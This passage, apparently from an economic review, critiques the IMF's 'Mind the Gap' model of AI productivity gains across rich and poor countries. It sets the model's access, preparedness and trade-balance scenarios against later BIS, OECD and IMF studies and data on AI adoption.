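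Allen and colleagues simulate a boom centred on one country and report averages for years three to five, when American firms are importing large amounts of equipment. Cerutti and colleagues simulate a simultaneous productivity gain in every region and mostly discuss year ten. The improvement in the American trade balance therefore seems to depend on the investment surge being modest and widely shared. AI investment in 2025 was large and concentrated, and it pushed the balance towards deficit.

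### If poorer countries have limited access

The limited-access scenario halves the high-case productivity gains of low-income countries (LICs) and of every emerging market except China. On average, GDP in the affected regions rises by about 1 percentage point less than in the baseline. Emerging markets lose more than LICs because they had more to gain. According to the paper's introduction, the US gain in this scenario is more than three times the LIC gain, which implies that the LIC gain is below about 1.8%.

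The results also allow a rough estimate of how much these regions gain from AI elsewhere. Their baseline GDP gains average about 3%. If all of this came from their own productivity, halving the productivity gain would lower GDP gains by 1.5 points, but they fall by only about 1. GDP gains in the model are close to proportional to the shocks, so removing the whole productivity gain would lower them by about 2 points. The remaining point, a third of the total, would then come from AI in advanced economies and China. This is an inference, because "Mind the Gap" does not simulate a world in which only some regions gain. The estimate may understate the benefit from abroad, because each affected region also loses some trade gains when its equally restricted neighbours grow less.

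Better access to AI in poorer countries would also help advanced economies, which is why "Mind the Gap" calls it a potential "win-win". But restricting access changes output in advanced economies only slightly, so this gain gives them little economic incentive to share the technology.

Cerutti and colleagues exempt China because it has its own chip industry, large data centres and plenty of data. They also note that Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba have narrowed the gap with American AI models despite export controls, partly by training models more cheaply and releasing some of them openly.

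Exempting China is still odd, because China is a main target of the export controls that inspired the scenario, which cuts off Chile and Malaysia instead. Part of the argument for exempting China also applies to other countries, since anyone can download an open model. "Mind the Gap" describes DeepSeek as a reason for optimism in countries that lag behind. China's ability to make chips is harder for other countries to copy.

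China produces 16.8% of world GDP, about as much as the three restricted groups together. If restrictions also halved China's productivity gain, its GDP gain would fall from 3.5% to perhaps 2%, judging by how strongly GDP responds to productivity elsewhere in the model. The loss of world GDP from the restrictions would then roughly double.

The scenario is also unclear about the rest of the world. "Mind the Gap" doesn't include that group in its list of regions whose access falls to 0.5, although it otherwise treats the group like the low-income countries.

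### If poorer countries prepare better

The enhanced-preparedness scenario restores full access and raises each poorer group's preparedness score to that of its best-prepared member. Emerging Asia's score rises from 0.50 to 0.63, matching Malaysia's, and the other emerging markets' score rises from 0.50 to 0.59, matching Chile's. The score for LICs and the rest of the world rises from 0.38 to 0.48, which is higher than that of Senegal, the best-prepared LIC on the paper's list.

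Output in these groups rises, especially in the AI-intensive sector, and world GDP increases marginally. The gap between rich and poor countries narrows but remains large. The paper gives the new regional gains only in a chart, but its formula shows why they are limited. With a preparedness score of 0.48, LICs would get 37% of the American productivity gain instead of 27%. Even with America's score of 0.77, they would get only 59%, because fewer of their workers are in occupations that AI can help with, and better preparedness does not change that.

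The scenario raises the scores but omits the cost of the schools, power lines and networks needed to do so. Moving low-income countries from 0.38 to 0.48 would be a big change for a gain of perhaps half a percentage point of GDP over ten years, though such investments would also bring benefits unrelated to AI.

Cerutti and colleagues recommend that the least prepared countries start with digital infrastructure and education, and they single out skills and infrastructure as areas where low-income countries (LICs) are far behind the United States. Their own country scores suggest a different order. Regulation and ethics account for about a third of the gap between the eight LICs and the United States, digital infrastructure for a little over a quarter, and human capital and labour market policies for about a fifth, the smallest share. Infrastructure may still deserve priority because good regulation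 is of little use without electricity or an internet connection, but the index cannot capture this dependence because it simply averages its four components.

"Mind the Gap" also expresses hope that some countries will skip stages of development. It gives the example of M-Pesa, the Kenyan service that let people send and save money by phone when few had bank accounts. M-Pesa spread quickly partly because the existing banking system was limited. The formula cannot represent this kind of success, because in it weak infrastructure can only reduce a country's gain from AI.

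## How the assumptions compare with later models and observed AI use

Cerutti and colleagues acknowledge that "Mind the Gap" uses a stylised labour market and broad sectors, and that it assumes how AI will spread instead of modelling firms' decisions to adopt it. They also acknowledge that it leaves out how firms reorganise around a new technology and how AI affects inequality within countries. Later research deals mainly with adoption. It supports the model's ranking of regions but suggests that the poorest countries may gain less than the model predicts and that the effect on output depends heavily on investment.

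### Two later comparisons of rich and poor countries

The IMF formula assumes that exposure to AI is worth more in countries that are better prepared for it. Gambacorta, Kharroubi and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and growth in advanced and emerging economies*, looked for this pattern in actual growth figures. Their study, published by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), covers 16 industries in 56 economies from 2022 to 2023. In simplified form, they estimate:

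Growth(country, industry) = β × Preparedness(country) × Exposure(industry) + country effect + industry effect

The country effect removes anything that lifts all of a country's industries, and the industry effect removes anything that lifts an industry worldwide. The estimated β was positive, meaning that exposed industries pulled further ahead in better-prepared countries. When preparedness was one standard deviation higher, a typical difference between countries, the gap in annual growth between an industry near the top of the exposure ranking and one near the bottom was about two percentage points wider. Controlling for industrial robots barely changed the result.

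Two points in one year is too much to attribute to AI with confidence. In the IMF's high case, AI adds only about 0.4 points a year to American productivity, and in 2023 most firms were just starting to use generative AI. Well-prepared countries are also richer, and their banks and software companies may have grown faster for other reasons. Running the same regression on the years before ChatGPT would have helped rule this out, but the study reports no such test.

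To compare whole countries, Gambacorta and colleagues give each one the same rise in preparedness and weight its industries by size. Growth then rises by 0.6 points more in advanced economies than in Cambodia, the country with the smallest effect, and by about 0.4 points more in emerging and developing ones. These figures exclude whatever Cambodia itself gains. Advanced economies would gain 1.5 times as much as emerging and developing ones if Cambodia gained nothing, but only 1.2 times as much if it gained half a point. In a summary of the paper, Gambacorta, Kharroubi and colleagues add that many emerging economies would still grow faster than rich ones, but would catch up more slowly.

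The BIS and IMF rankings agree, but for different reasons. The BIS exercise gives every country the same rise in preparedness, so results differ only because of each country's mix of industries. Luxembourg and Hong Kong rank highest because of their large financial sectors, while Norway ranks low because of its large mining sector. In the IMF formula, low preparedness accounts for most of the shortfall in LICs. The agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems, since both studies use the IMF's preparedness index and exposure measures derived from the same source.

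*AI and the Global Productivity Divide*, an OECD paper by Chaar, Filippucci and colleagues (2025), suggests that the gap could be much wider for the poorest countries. It splits the gain from AI into how many people and firms adopt it, how many tasks it can help with, and how much it improves each task. The paper found no clear evidence that the improvement per task depends on a country's income, but adoption differs widely. Low-income countries have a preparedness score 45% as high as that of the United States, yet their use of ChatGPT per person is only about a tenth of the level in high-income countries.

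Chaar and colleagues point out that some shortages rule out AI use. Only 47% of people in low-income countries had electricity in 2023, and 59% have no formal schooling. A year of ChatGPT Plus costs about a quarter of the average annual income. Because the preparedness index is a simple average, it cannot capture these absolute barriers. Low-income countries have younger workforces, and young people adopt AI more readily, but the paper estimates that this would raise adoption by only 5% to 10%.

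If AI use in low-income countries stayed at a tenth of the rich-country level and productivity followed use, their TFP would rise by about 0.4% in the high case, instead of 1.2%. The lower figure is probably too pessimistic for a ten-year forecast, because AI is getting cheaper and its use is spreading. But it shows how much the model's estimate depends on treating preparedness as a stand-in for adoption.

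The IMF and OECD estimates are closer for emerging economies. In OECD projections cited by Chaar and colleagues, AI adds 0.05 to 0.3 percentage points a year to growth in less prepared economies over the next decade, with larger gains later. The IMF's high case for emerging markets other than China, about 0.3 points a year, is at the top of that range. The OECD also finds bigger differences among rich countries than the IMF does. In one OECD scenario, Italy and Japan gain only about half as much labour productivity as the United States, whereas the IMF formula gives each country's region nearly 80% of the US TFP gain.

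### Output when firms choose whether to adopt

*Unlocking AI-Led Productivity Growth in the United Kingdom* (Bellon, Deb and colleagues, 2026), an IMF study published in July 2026, uses the same family of models as the benchmark in "Mind the Gap". In its version, firms compare the cost of AI with the wages of the people who do each task, and automate the tasks that save the most. In its model, AI raises British TFP by 1.4% after ten years and output by 8%. The high case in "Mind the Gap" has a larger TFP gain (3.4%) but a smaller GDP gain (4.7%) for the region that includes Britain.

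The difference comes from what AI does to capital. In GIMF, a productivity gain makes workers and machines more productive in the same proportion. In the British model, AI moves tasks from workers to machines, so firms need more capital for every unit of output. If hours worked stay the same and capital earns a little over a third of income, the figures imply that the capital stock grows by about 18%:

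Output gain = TFP gain + capital's share × growth in capital

8% ≈ 1.4% + 0.36 × 18%

If TFP rose by 1.4% without this shift, output would end up only about 2% higher. Most of the 8% therefore comes from investment, and people have to save or borrow to pay for it.

Bellon and colleagues assume that AI will raise capital's share of income by about 10 percentage points in the long run, which they say matches its rise in Britain between 1980 and 2014. A year earlier, Rockall and colleagues used the same precedent but put that rise at 5.5 points. Emma Rockall co-wrote both papers, but the later one does not explain the change. The forecast for Britain also assumes that the government first fixes the country's slow planning system, high energy costs and shortage of finance for growing firms.

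A shift of income from workers to owners of capital also affects inequality, which "Mind the Gap" leaves out. Bellon and colleagues note that in earlier work with this model, average wages rise but many workers earn less, and wealth becomes more unequal.

The British study also separates factors that the preparedness index combines into a single number. Halving the regulatory constraints on AI adds 1.7 points to British output by year ten, and halving the extra pay that AI specialists command adds 1.6 points. Regulation matters more as AI gets cheaper, because cost stops being the main obstacle. In "Mind the Gap", by contrast, preparedness scales the gain by the same proportion every year. According to the British study, the two reforms together could raise the output gain by two thirds. That fits the figures for year five, but by year ten the separate effects add up to an increase of only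 about 40%.

### Restricted access as a higher price

"Mind the Gap" represents restricted access to AI by halving a region's productivity gain. Bellon and colleagues instead raise the cost of adopting foreign AI and let firms decide whether it is still worthwhile. They also test a case in which Britain has its own AI, which is only 90% as effective as foreign AI and costs no more than foreign AI did before the increase. The table shows the percentage rise in British TFP after five years.

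| Increase in the cost of foreign AI | Without a British alternative | With a British alternative |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| 15% | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| 25% | 0.08 | 0.30 |
| 40% | 0 | 0.30 |

A 15% increase removes slightly more than half of the gain. A 25% increase also cuts the output gain from 3.3% to 0.5%, a loss of about £82 billion a year. With a British alternative, the UK keeps 57% of its TFP gain even in the worst case. The IMF's assumption of a halving is therefore mild for a country with no substitute for foreign AI, but about right for one with a good substitute.

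However, these losses are mostly delays. In the study, the cost of AI falls in a straight line to a fifth of its starting level over 17 years. By year five it has fallen by 24%, so a 25% increase returns it to roughly its year-one level, when few firms used AI. In year ten, the same increase would set firms back by less than three years. The study reports losses only for year five, when they look largest. By contrast, restricted access in "Mind the Gap" halves the gain throughout.

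Poor countries could wait much longer, because where wages are low, AI has to become cheaper still before it is worth buying.

Restrictions on access vary by product. In June 2026, Bellon and colleagues judged that British firms could still use leading foreign models on broadly competitive terms. But they note that the United States has taken 15% to 25% of the revenue from AI chips sold to certain countries, and they use this to justify the cost increases they simulate. Because the study attributes at least 30% of the cost of adopting AI to labour, a 25% charge on chips would raise the total cost by at most 17.5%.

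Models that anyone can download make restrictions less harmful. Bellon and colleagues cite evidence that open models come within 2% of the best ones on routine tests, although the Chinese company DeepSeek reaches only about 74% of the top score on a harder set. Some models also cost far less to run. In the OECD paper, Chaar and colleagues report that one model scored 52% on a standard set of coding, maths and language problems for as little as €20, while OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 69% for more than €900. Both models are now old, but many firms would still accept somewhat worse results at a small fraction of the price.

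A firm that downloads a model still needs computers and electricity to run it. Most firms in poor countries will probably rent AI from distant data centres instead. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic ran any data centres in Africa when the OECD paper came out in December 2025. A single access multiplier cannot distinguish a ban on chips, which limits local data centres, from a ban on the best models, which cheaper models can partly replace.

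### Who uses AI

Data on actual use offer a partial check on the exposure measure. *The Jagged Global Economy* (Murugan, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) calculates average exposure for 141 countries from the jobs people do there, using newer ratings of occupations than the IMF's, and compares it with figures from three AI companies. Exposure alone explains 77% of the variation between countries in use of Anthropic's Claude, 81% of the variation in their ranking by ChatGPT use, and 61% of the variation in Microsoft's estimates of how many people use generative AI.

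That strong correlation does not show that exposure causes adoption. Countries with many exposed jobs are also rich and have many office workers. Once Murugan and colleagues account for national income and the share of white-collar jobs, exposure adds almost nothing to the prediction. The data are therefore equally consistent with the simpler explanation that people use AI because they can afford it and work at a computer. The study also has no exposure estimate for China, where "Mind the Gap" expresses particular doubts about its own measure.

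The size of the gap in AI use between countries depends on how use is measured. Luxembourg, the most exposed country, is 2.6 times as exposed as Burundi, the least exposed. The fitted trend for Claude implies that people in Luxembourg use it roughly 300 times as much as people in Burundi. In Microsoft's data, the fitted trend is a straight line, and the share of working-age people who use AI rises by about 20 percentage points for each 0.1 increase in exposure. The IMF formula makes gains proportional to exposure, but neither dataset gives much reason to expect that.

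Evidence on businesses supports the idea behind the preparedness index, at least in richer countries. Bellon and colleagues compared the share of firms using AI in 30 countries in mid-2025. Skills, digital infrastructure and openness to trade together explain 76% of the variation. An increase of one standard deviation in infrastructure goes with adoption that is 7.3 percentage points higher, compared with 5.7 for skills and 1.9 for openness. Only infrastructure and skills remain statistically significant after controlling for income. Bellon and colleagues call skills the most important driver, based on how much of the variation each factor explains on its own, but the larger coefficient on infrastructure makes that ranking uncertain. The data come mainly from a European survey, so they provide little evidence about countries where many people lack electricity.

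The United States also has no lead in business adoption of AI. About 36% of American firms used AI in mid-2025, compared with 37% in the European Union and 34% in Britain. These surveys count a firm that uses a chatbot for emails the same as one that has rebuilt its claims department around AI.

Adoption data cannot yet test the productivity gains the IMF predicts, because they count users or messages, some of them for homework or recipes, rather than the resulting output. The predicted gains are also small compared with ordinary swings in growth. In the high case, AI adds about 0.4 percentage points a year to total factor productivity in the United States and 0.1 points in low-income countries, which a good harvest or a mild recession could hide. A better test would follow similar firms that adopted AI at different times, in both rich and poor countries.

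### Current accounts since 2025

"Mind the Gap" predicts that AI will improve the current accounts of advanced economies. The US deficit shrank from 4.0% of GDP in 2024 to 3.6% in 2025, but not because of AI. Allen and colleagues attribute the change to higher government saving, partly from tariff revenue, and to lower total investment, even though investment in technology rose. Household saving fell, partly because rising share prices made people wealthier.

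AI seems to have made the American trade deficit larger than it would otherwise have been. Allen and colleagues calculate that if American trade in AI-related goods had grown only as fast as other trade in 2025, the deficit would have shrunk by 0.6% of GDP instead of staying at about 3%. This simple accounting holds everything else constant. Without the AI boom, some of the money would probably have been spent on other imports, so the true effect may be smaller.

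The direction fits the British study, in which AI requires a lot of new capital, better than it fits "Mind the Gap". But one year of data is not enough to rule out a later improvement, once the investment slows.

Tariffs make it harder to test the model against data from 2025. American companies rushed to import goods before the tariff announcement in April 2025 and imported less afterwards. By the end of the year, the average tariff was above 17%. The dollar fell sharply after the announcement, but Allen and colleagues link this to investors' worries about policy and government debt. The fall is therefore not evidence for the depreciation that "Mind the Gap" predicts from AI.

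Two of the report's forward-looking scenarios show that government borrowing can also hide the effect of AI. Both include the same American AI boom, with business investment 2.5% above the forecast by 2030. In one, the United States borrows more while demand in China and productivity in the euro area stay weak, and the world's current account imbalances grow by 0.4% of world GDP. In the other, the United States cuts its borrowing while China and the euro area carry out reforms, and the imbalances shrink by 0.5%.

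AI's economic effect may be clearest in the countries that supply the hardware. Taiwan's current account surplus grew by $47 billion in 2025 and South Korea's by $23 billion, as the United States bought more technology from both. The IMF formula includes only the gains from using AI, not the income from making the equipment.

### Who earns the income from AI

GIMF does not include foreign ownership of companies or payments to AI providers for the productivity gains. The British study shows how much this could matter. Of its 8% rise in output, about 1.4 points are a true efficiency gain and the rest is the return on additional capital. Britain keeps nearly all of the 8% if British savers own that capital, but only about 1.4% if foreign companies own it, and less if those companies charge more than their costs. Bellon and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem in a footnote, saying that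 payments to foreign providers could make the output gains overstate what Britain itself produces.

Foreign share ownership can also spread the gains from AI. According to Allen and colleagues, foreigners now hold more equity in American companies than Americans hold in foreign companies, so some of the profits of American AI companies go to investors in other countries. This helps countries with large savings, such as Norway or Japan, much more than low-income countries, which have little to invest.

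The model also leaves out the money that migrants send home. In Tajikistan, this money equalled 48% of GDP in 2024, and most of it comes from Russia. Murugan and colleagues argue that Tajikistan is therefore more exposed to AI than its own jobs suggest, because Russian jobs are more exposed. They assume that migrants have the average exposure of the country they work in, which probably overstates the risk, since many Tajiks in Russia work on building sites rather than in offices. AI could help these workers by making Russia richer and raising demand for builders, or hurt them by pushing office workers to compete for the same jobs.
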